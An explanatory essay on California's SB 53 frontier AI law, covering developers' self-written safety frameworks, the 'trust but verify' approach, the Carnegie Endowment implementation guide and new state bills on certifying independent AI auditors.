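Under SB 53, developers write their own safety frameworks and publish summaries of their own tests. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which called it "trust but verify". So far, the law relies more on developers' own accounts than on checks of those accounts. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, warns that without a strong requirement for outside checks, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

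In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting the law into practice. The guide defends having companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, because they have most of the technical expertise, while government bodies check their claims. It calls the law a first step and says that California needs stronger evaluators and enough information about serious incidents.

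The state also has to decide how detailed the frameworks must be. An auditor can check a promise to pause a release when attacks succeed more than 1% of the time in a named test, but not a promise to take "appropriate" measures.

The Carnegie report also shows how small the pool of experts is. By the time it came out, one contributor had moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to the California agency that receives developers' reports under SB 53. The report discloses all three moves, and they don't make its advice wrong. Rules barring everyone with such ties would leave the state few people to choose from.

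Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. In California, the governor has signed two bills on AI auditing, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can check AI systems against state law, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors with standards for independence. The state has until January 2028 to certify the organisations, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Until then, a developer in California can largely choose its own evaluator and negotiate what that evaluator may see.
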